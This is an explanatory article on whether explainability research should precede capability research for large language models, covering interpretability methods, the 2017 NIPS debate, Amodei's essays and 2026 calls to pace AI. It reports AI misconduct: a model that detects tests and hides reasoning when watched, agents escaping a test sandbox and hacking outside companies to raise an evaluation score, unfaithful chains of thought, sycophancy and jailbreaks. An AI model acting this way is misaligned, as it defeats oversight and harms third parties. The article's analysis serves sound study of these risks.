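# Explainability research and capability research in large language models: the dispute over which should come first

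## What the two kinds of research are, and how the dispute began

A large language model is a computer program that repeatedly predicts the next word in a text, which lets it answer questions, translate or write code. Capability research seeks functional advances, which are improvements in what a model can do, as measured by its performance on tasks. Explainability research tries to show how or why a model produces its outputs. Models have improved faster than researchers have learned to explain them, and researchers disagree about whether explanation should catch up before models become more capable.

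### How training works, and why nobody can read off the reasons

A large language model starts as a neural network, a set of billions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers and initially set at random. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, the network receives passages from an enormous body of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts each number slightly to make the correct prediction more probable. Many repetitions of this produce a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample requests paired with good responses, and then on people's judgements of its responses.

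Nobody writes a rule for finding state capitals. Whatever procedure the network uses emerged because it improved the network's guesses, and that procedure is spread across the numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

The developers can inspect every number in the model, but they lack a way to translate those numbers into terms people understand. The natural unit to look at is the neuron, a single element of the network whose activity rises and falls with the input, but one neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and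 so cannot give each concept its own neuron. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to the characters of an alphabet, which take on meaning only in combination, and nobody yet knows how the neurons combine.

### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

Some models are interpretable by design, meaning that people can read their structure directly. For example, a linear model of a patient's risk has the form *y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + …*, where each *x* is a fact about the patient and each *k* is the weight the model gives it. The weight on age shows how much each additional year adds to the prediction. A small decision tree is also easy to read. But Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that when two inputs rise and fall together, a linear model's weights are no longer a good guide to what each input contributes.

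A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a finished model's behaviour. These explanations are popular because they leave the model unchanged. They can also be wrong about the model, which makes them controversial. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what actually caused the output. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has urged people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead.

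Researchers have never settled on a vocabulary. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "interpretability" for both transparency and post hoc explanation, and often praised it without saying which they meant. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found little consensus on what interpretability was or how to measure it. Many researchers now use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but "explainability" is the more convenient term for all of this work.

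### One question, six methods

A competent model answers "Austin" when asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised the answer from a very similar sentence in its training data. The main types of explainability method give quite different evidence about which of these happened.

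Feature attribution scores each word of the question by how much it contributed to the answer. The simplest version deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of "Austin" falls. Gradient versions compute the derivative of the output with respect to each input, ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ⱼ, which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in word *j*. Both versions give each word a score, presumably high for "Dallas" and "capital" and low for "the". "Texas" cannot get a score, because it is not in the question. Deletion can also mislead, because models sometimes stay confident after the deletions have reduced a question to nonsense, as Zhao and colleagues note.

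A probe is a small, separate classifier trained on the network's internal activity. The researcher records that activity on many prompts that mention cities, then trains the probe to name the state from the activity alone. High accuracy would mean that information about Texas is present when the model processes "Dallas", but not that the model uses it.

A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that need. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a long list of components, with a penalty for using more than a few at once. The penalty leads many of the components to each represent a single recognizable theme. Researchers call these components features too, though they are inside the network and are not words of the input. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects such features, lists one from GPT-2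 small, an early and tiny language model, that another language model labeled "references to the state of Texas". In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models.

To learn how features work together, researchers look for circuits, which are chains of features in which one drives the next. Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit for the Dallas sentence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. They first trained a stand-in for parts of the network, built from 30 million features, and then computed which features had raised or lowered the activity of others on this one prompt. In the resulting diagram, the features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", promote the answer Austin. They also found a shortcut operating alongside this two-step route,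 so the model was using both reasoning and memory.

However, the diagram describes the stand-in, which copies the real network imperfectly. Researchers check the diagram by steering the model, which means turning chosen features of its internal activity up or down by hand and watching what it writes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, it answered Sacramento. Changes in output like these are much better evidence that the Texas step contributes to the answer than a label or a correlation is. Steering can also be used to control a model. *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (Axios, 2024) described it as adjusting the dials directly, without retraining. Steering used this way has to be measured against simpler methods, called baselines, such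 as rewording the prompt or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

The easiest method is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought. For the Dallas question, it would probably read "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." This is the only one of the six kinds of explanation that a layperson can read without help, but its faithfulness is the most doubtful. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic then traced the same sum inside the network and found parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the total and another determining its last digit. Claude gave that account after answering, but a chain of thought written before the answer can go wrong in a similar way, and Anthropic found examples of that too.

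Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal parts and computations. It includes work on sparse autoencoders and circuits, and also steering when researchers use it to test a mechanism. The Dallas case is the field's leading example, but it is not typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. The methods also do not yet form a single science. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that the field uses several kinds of explanation without a clear account of how they differ.

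### The dispute before language models

Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that early artificial intelligence programs drew logical inferences from symbols and could print a trace of the steps, though users often found the trace unhelpful and the programs broke down on real-world problems. The methods that replaced them, they say, worked far better but were opaque. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme to make AI explainable, the first large government effort on the subject. It was meant for users such as intelligence analysts, who must decide whether to pass on items that software has flagged as suspicious, often wrongly. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

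The programme became known for a graph that plots learning performance against explainability. Neural networks are high on performance and low on explainability, decision trees are the reverse, and everything else lies roughly along a line between them. Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", meaning that its points are illustrations rather than measurements. To improve on this trade-off, DARPA funded work on neural networks that learn more explainable features, on improving models that people can read, and on methods that treat any model as a black box and infer a simpler approximation from its behaviour. Future developers could then choose a point in what DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* calls the "performance-versus-explainability trade space". Mumuni and Mumuni printed a version of the graph in 2025, after the programme had ended, with the caveat that simple models are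 competitive on simpler problems.

If the picture is right, making a model explainable reduces its accuracy, and the argument is about when to accept that loss. This was roughly the state of the question in December 2017, when NIPS (now NeurIPS), the main machine learning conference, met in Long Beach, California. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) collected the papers of a symposium held there on 7 December, which included a moderated debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, one of the symposium's organisers, argued that it is, while Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that it is not.

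Caruana's best evidence was a medical case from the 1990s, which Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) also used in a tutorial. Researchers had built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one rule learned from the data was that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, so they treat these patients aggressively, and the treatment explains the good survival figures. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the people most in need of care. People caught the error because they could read the rule. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana agrees with DARPA that the most accurate models are usually the least intelligible, and concludes that this limits how accurate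 a model a hospital can safely use.

According to people who heard the debate, LeCun answered that testing is what ultimately counts. Regulators approve drugs after staged trials, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He would choose good prediction over good interpretability. On the pneumonia case, he conceded only the need to test carefully.

That concession applies to more cases than it seems to. Researchers usually test a model on records held back from training, and those records would have come from the same hospitals, where asthmatics got the same intensive treatment, so the bad rule would have passed. A trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice could have exposed the rule, but with some harm to the patients. So the disagreement is over whether the available tests resemble the conditions of use. LeCun's position is hard to fault where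 they do and failures cause little harm, but it looks much weaker in a hospital.

A second dispute at the same conference was about whether researchers understood their own methods. Synced (2017) reported that Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award for an older paper, said machine learning had become "alchemy" because so many of its methods worked without anyone knowing why. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong. He wrote that he had nothing against understanding, but that in the history of technology the working artefact has almost always come before the theory.

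### What language models changed

In 2017, both sides could picture a choice between two models for the same job. A hospital can fit a neural network and a readable model to the same patients, compare their error rates, and decide whether the difference justifies using the model it can't read. Developers of language models don't have that choice, because all the systems that answer open-ended questions are opaque. The closest thing to a readable ancestor is the n-gram model, which is essentially a very large table of counts used to estimate the probability of a word from the few words before it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) says the field abandoned n-gram models because they predicted poorly when the relevant context was long, and because the number of probabilities to calculate grew exponentially. Neither an n-gram model nor a decision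 tree is a realistic alternative to Claude, and the paper still describes large language models as black boxes in general.

At least for tasks that only a language model can do, this ruled out the easiest compromise, which was to use a readable model wherever the stakes are high. The remaining question was whether to keep building stronger models while the explanation of current ones is so incomplete, and how to divide effort between the two kinds of research.

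The old arguments still carried over. Potts (2025), who works on interpretability, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still meets colleagues who think quality and interpretability inherently conflict, and others who tell him that AI is engineering and should be judged by results. He refers the first group to the 2017 debate and replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things. This is only partly persuasive, because people designed the training procedure, not the strategies it produced. But he is right about access, since a researcher can record every value in a network and rerun it with one part altered, which no biologist can do with an animal.

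Researchers now take three broad positions. Supporters of the interpretability-first view want a secure understanding of models before anyone builds or deploys stronger ones. Supporters of the capability-first view would build systems and test their performance first, then explain them where that is useful or possible. Advocates of integration, including Cambria and colleagues in a 2024 survey, want explainability to be part of designing, training and releasing a model rather than a separate later stage.

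## The case for understanding models before making them stronger

The interpretability-first view rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Tests of a model's behaviour cannot rule out hidden faults.
2. A good enough examination of its internals could.
3. Capability is advancing faster than anyone's ability to carry out such an examination.
4. A hidden fault in a sufficiently capable model could cause harm that nobody can undo.

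The conclusion is that either researchers must come to understand models faster or developers must slow the growth of the models' capabilities. The argument depends on the fourth premise. If that premise were false, developers could release a model, wait for its faults to show and repair them, as they do with most software.

Behaviour tests fall short partly because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the requests that users will send. For example, developers learn of a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its developer's rules, only when somebody finds it. Worse, a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, safety testers found that Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026, could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When they told Astra that someone was reading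 its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning.

### Amodei's race

The best-known statement of this view is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in April 2025. He thought nobody could stop AI progress, but people could still influence the order in which things get built. He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of models, and he wanted interpretability to mature before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

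He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a model's tendency to lie, its drive for power or its vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would use it as doctors do, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. In a footnote he added that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the results of the scan. A model trained this way might learn to pass the scan without the problem being fixed, and the scan would then have the same weakness as the behaviour tests.

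He based his optimism on recent results. Researchers could now trace a model's steps and pick out millions of concepts inside it, he wrote, and they could do neither a year earlier. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI" for AI models within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI with the abilities of a nation of brilliant people, could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the powerful systems would arrive three to nine years before the MRI. Anthropic set itself the nearer and more modest goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

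To improve the odds, he wanted many more people to work on the problem, including academics, neuroscientists and Anthropic's competitors. He warned the competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and told them to invest too if they didn't like that. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He did not want governments to require the scans, because the methods were too young for a law to specify. He also wanted strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and democracies could use part of that time to get interpretability right.

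Two extra years would move the powerful systems from 2027 to 2029 at the latest, still before the earliest date Amodei gave for the scan. Export controls would therefore close the gap only if the extra researchers also brought the scan forward. Amodei answers that the race is not all or nothing, since each advance in understanding lets developers find more faults. That is reasonable, but his argument then depends heavily on how much partial understanding is worth.

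Amodei's forecast for capability has changed little since then. In January 2026 he argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away, Semafor reported. A month later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of the country of geniuses within ten years. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, interpreted him as expecting it within a few years and possibly in 2026. Depending on when in that range such AI arrives, interpretability could be ready in time or far behind.

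### What the view demands

People who accept the premises can still make very different demands. The mildest is to spend more on understanding models while capability research continues. Amodei's call for more researchers and his disclosure rules are both of this kind. This demand costs little, and a developer can meet it without delaying any releases.

A much stricter position is that nobody should deploy a powerful model without understanding it. Amodei came close to this in 2025, when he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He expected scans to become a key part of how developers test the most capable models, but he did not say how much understanding would be enough. He opposed a legal mandate because he thought the methods were too young for a law to specify the scan. If he is right, a company that scans its models voluntarily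 will also struggle to know when it has scanned enough.

The strictest demand is to stop training stronger models until researchers understand the present ones. The best reason for going this far is an incident in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounted that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule about releasing models would not have prevented the incident, because it happened before any release.

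Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, compares AI to a bridge that experts disagree about, with some seeing a small chance of catastrophe and others a very large one. He says the authorities would close such a bridge at once. The comparison is good on the burden of proof but leaves out the harm closing the bridge would do. Amodei, who says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, counts delay as a harm, and he fears that authoritarian states would keep building AI.

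A ban on further training might also deprive researchers of things worth studying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models a "gold mine" of insight. If he is right, this objection to a ban was sound in 2023 but is much weaker now, because researchers could learn a lot from the models they already have.

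### When a person is owed a reason

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin made another argument for understanding first, which does not depend on claims about very powerful AI. She argued that a post hoc explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because it would then be equivalent to the black box and nobody would need the original. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell which group their own case is in.

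One of Rudin's main examples was COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It draws on a long questionnaire, and its maker keeps the formula secret, so a clerk's typing error can change a score without the defendant or the judge noticing. Rudin contrasted it with a model of three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences. Anyone can check this model by hand, and she reported that it was about as accurate. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

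That condition limits how far Rudin's rule applies to language models, since no readable model can do the same range of tasks. But a court or a hospital seldom needs that range. Readable models can rank patients by risk from their records, and her argument applies in full to a hospital that uses a language model for this because it already has one.

Some laws entitle people to an explanation of decisions that affect them. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires decisions to be explainable, so opacity is a legal barrier to using AI at all. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is broader. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system if the decision has legal or similarly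 significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

This requires less than an explanation of how the network works. A bank could reply that the system gave the application a low score, and that income and existing debts were the main factors, without anyone knowing how the network computed the score. But the bank might be wrong about those factors, and would have trouble finding out if the model was opaque. The legal argument is therefore a good reason to keep opaque models out of particular decisions, but almost no reason to hold back language models in general.

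### How much partial understanding is worth

The second premise concerns a good enough examination, and nobody has one yet. Suppose developers believe there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden fault. They run a scan that catches 60% of such faults and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The chance of a fault is now

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%.

A scan that catches 95% of faults would lower the risk to about 0.6%. Either figure would probably be acceptable for a tool that drafts letters, but even 0.6% is hard to accept for a system that could cause irreversible damage. Running the weaker scan again doesn't help much, because it will tend to miss the same faults.

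In practice developers don't know the catch rate. They can estimate it by planting faults and seeing how many their colleagues find, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in training. Present methods also cover only a small part of a model. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of the model's concepts at most. When a search of those features finds no fault, there may still be one where nobody looked, as with behaviour tests.

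Partial understanding of a model is still useful because it can miss different problems from those that tests miss. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, researchers may be able to find signs of that recognition inside the model. A developer with both kinds of evidence therefore knows more than one who only runs more tests. This seems enough to support a limited release with monitoring, but not enough to justify releasing a very powerful system mainly because a scan of its internals found no problems.

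Anthropic's goal for 2027 is a scan that reliably detects most problems, so even a scan that met the goal would miss some. Anthropic has not yet met it, though the deadline has not passed, and Amodei does not seem to think the work is nearly done. In September 2026 he proposed using the time gained by a slowdown for interpretability, better operations, alignment with human values, and more testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

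### The grounds for slowing down in 2026

In 2026, several people at the leading companies called for slower progress, or for the means to bring it about, and OpenAI paused some of its training. The people involved mostly gave reasons other than the need to understand models first, so these events were not clearly a victory for the interpretability-first view.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) described it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories warned that capability might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (full text reprinted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government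 to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention research on model internals.

Some of the signatories work on that, including Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda wrote that he signed because companies have incentives to go as fast as they can and coordination needs preparation. A DeepMind colleague who signed as Xerxes came closer to the interpretability-first argument. He wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters, and that the world needs the option of a slowdown until they can.

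In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and argued that companies should start slowing down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. By pacing, Amodei meant that companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training, and that outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would confirm this. Under this plan, a company could satisfy the evaluators without being able to explain how its model works.

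In 2025 he had doubted that companies would slow down without truly compelling evidence of danger, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". Instead, the agents' behaviour in the attack persuaded him. The attack is therefore evidence that outsiders can discover a serious fault from behaviour alone. It also shows the risk of waiting to discover faults that way, since two companies had already suffered break-ins by then.

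OpenAI's pauses followed the same pattern. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. OpenAI also stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The testers then told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway, 80,000 Hours reported. A rule against deploying powerful models without understanding them would have stopped that release. OpenAI withdrew the planned GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures, according to Zvi's *AI #188*, but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

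That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary commitments to legislation, proposing risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. He still counted the ability to look inside a model among the things that determine whether people keep control of it, along with careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back. His demands on companies were much tougher than in 2025, when he had asked only for disclosure, but interpretability was no longer central to them.

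### Whether a company in the race can hold the view

Anthropic is the best-known advocate of understanding models first, and it also builds some of the strongest models. Amodei defends doing both as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing encourages others to race, which does more harm than good if even the best current practices are inadequate.

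Other critics look at the company's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the proposal might be sincere but thought it would also help the leading companies strategically. Both points are fair and are good reasons to want outside evaluators, but they don't affect whether behaviour tests can find hidden faults.

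Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its motives. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi listed complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Calvin also objected to a new version of Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, which dropped the commitment to slow or stop on its own when it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered with decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, among them delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that two months after Amodei's call to slow down, Anthropic had a new model out and was selling its shares on the stock market.

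None of this conflicts with wanting faster research on understanding models, which Anthropic funds. It is harder for the company to hold that nobody should deploy a powerful model without understanding it, because it must then maintain that its current models are not yet powerful enough for the rule to apply. It makes that judgement itself, while competitors threaten its sales. OpenAI's framework openly allows for this pressure by letting the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. A frontier company could accept a ban on further training only if it bound everyone, and Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

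Amodei does make one promise that resembles the stricter demands. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. A reliable scan would be one way, but by Amodei's 2025 estimate it would not exist before 2030.

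## The case for building first and explaining later

Supporters of the capability-first view would keep building stronger models without waiting for a reliable scan of their internals. They point out that engineers have usually built things before anyone could explain them, that doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully knows, and that AI advanced fastest when researchers stopped relying on their own understanding. They also argue that stronger models may be able to explain how models work.

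### Steam engines before thermodynamics

In his 2017 reply to Rahimi, LeCun wrote that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. He explained this pattern by saying that theorists like simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. If he is right, building stronger models helps bring about a theory of them. A column in Quanta Magazine (2021) supported the steam example, noting that the laws of thermodynamics became apparent only after a long, confusing period of building and improving engines.

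LeCun's other example is the history of neural networks. For some simpler models, the training error is convex, meaning that it forms a single bowl when plotted against the model's adjustable numbers, so moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's error has many dips, and nobody could guarantee that training would end in a good one. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks often worked very well. If everyone had kept insisting on guarantees, large language models might not exist.

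Rahimi conceded much of this in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreeing that alchemical methods speed researchers up and fix immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and theorems to teach newcomers what the experts knew by intuition. He worried most about where people use the results. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services, but that he wanted rigorous knowledge behind systems that govern health care and civil debate.

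Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, rejected the historical comparison. He told VentureBeat that earlier engineers built on natural science, so they understood the underlying mechanisms. That was not true of steam. In the 1830s many people believed that boilers exploded because the water inside split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen caught fire.

A better reply is to accept LeCun's history and point to the harm done during the delay. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argues that technology has often advanced faster than the science behind it, and that this has always led to more accidents until the science caught up. High-pressure steam engines exploded often in the first half of the nineteenth century. Engineers soon learned a lot about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but much less about how pressure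 built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. Their safety devices failed because they did not understand what happened inside the boiler. Leveson writes that accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers worked this out, well after the middle of the century.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. But steamboat travel on the western rivers was getting safer throughout. The paper's yearly figures average about 0.18 deaths per million person-miles for 1831–1840, 0.09 for 1841–1850 and 0.04 for 1851–1860. Much of the improvement came from craftsmen who made many small changes to the machinery. For example, boats began to carry a pump that kept the boiler supplied with water at the dock. Crews knew that explosions tended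 to happen when the boiler water was low, though they did not know why.

Scientific research also helped. From 1831 to 1836, a federally funded team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran careful experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers read the team's report, and the confusion lasted until at least 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report that quoted the earlier one at length. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this kind of research may have done more for safety than regulation did.

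So building first worked for steam, but it killed many people. People could tolerate this because each explosion did limited harm (one of the most notorious, on the *Moselle* in 1838, killed 151 people) and the survivors could improve the next boat. LeCun's argument therefore holds for AI systems whose failures are similarly limited, but it does not address the risk of irreversible harm. The Franklin Institute also did its experiments while the steamboats kept running, which suggests that people can work on understanding a technology while they are still building it.

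### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. By his account, researchers repeatedly build what they know into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and somebody overtakes them with a simpler method that uses far more computation.

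The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that used much more computation beat systems based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes these results to the exponential fall in the cost of computation, which improves methods that can use more computation but not those that depend on what their designers know.

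Language models fit this pattern well. In an excerpt from *The God Test*, Wright (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of neural networks, said that a system with no linguistic knowledge works much better. Hinton then corrected himself, saying that such a system does have a lot of linguistic knowledge, but people did not put it there. Fortune (2023) reported that he had come to regret his life's work because bad actors could misuse AI, a concern that does not undermine his point about what works.

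"The Bitter Lesson" is a problem for anyone who wants models to be interpretable by design. Sutton warns against building human knowledge into AI systems, and making a model reason through concepts that people have chosen does this. He also thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

But Sutton's evidence is all about building knowledge into systems, so it has little bearing on whether people can read knowledge out of them afterwards. Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet without restricting how the model had learned. Sutton's reasoning may even help researchers choose between explainability methods. It seems to favour sparse autoencoders over probes, because autoencoders rely less on human choices and can grow with the computing budget.

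Potts also replies that understanding can help people find methods that scale. His example is how transformers, the type of network behind current language models, represent word order. Early versions gave each position in the text its own code. Researchers studied what models learned from these codes, identified their limitations and developed schemes that coped with much longer texts. Potts says that simply scaling up the old codes would not have been enough. He counts this work as interpretability only "in a broad sense", though, and a sceptic could fairly call it ordinary engineering analysis. The example shows that Sutton's lesson is compatible with studying models closely, but not that mechanistic interpretability produced the improvement.

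### Tested reliability

Doctors have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works, relying on evidence that patients improve. Testing has also shown that some plausible medical explanations were wrong and led to harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers expected beta-carotene and vitamin A supplements to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a large trial early when those who took the supplements got more cancer.

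Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, told VentureBeat that interpretability is valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour in language models. He warned against what researchers call the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can use or regulate a system responsibly without fully understanding its internals. People judge most technologies by whether they work reliably in real conditions. Many of the best safety measures, such as a filter that checks each response after the model has written it, also work without examining the model's internals.

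Potts defends interpretability, but he gives a good example for Kapoor's side. In 2025 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, became extremely sycophantic. People discovered this from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit inside the model to do this. Potts admits that he has no comparable example of interpretability succeeding in safety. But people found the problem only after the sycophantic version was released, so the case is better evidence that studying behaviour helps repair faults than that it catches them before release.

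The comparison with drugs has a weakness. A drug trial is informative because the pill tested is the same as the pill sold and cannot detect that it is in a trial. Developers may replace a language model within months, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Leveson notes that engineers could test the simpler systems of the past for all unwanted interactions between parts, but can no longer do so because systems have grown more complex.

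Adding safeguards also makes the system more complex. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software in case one went wrong. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the part that managed the two versions. Kapoor's filters may well be worth having, but developers would need to test them together with the model rather than assume that each layer makes it safer.

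Testing is weakest against an opponent. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. A codemaker then could know at most that nobody had yet broken the cipher, and an enemy who had broken it would keep quiet. Jailbreaks leave AI developers in much the same position. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial behaviour tests in the near term, but he invests in interpretability because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

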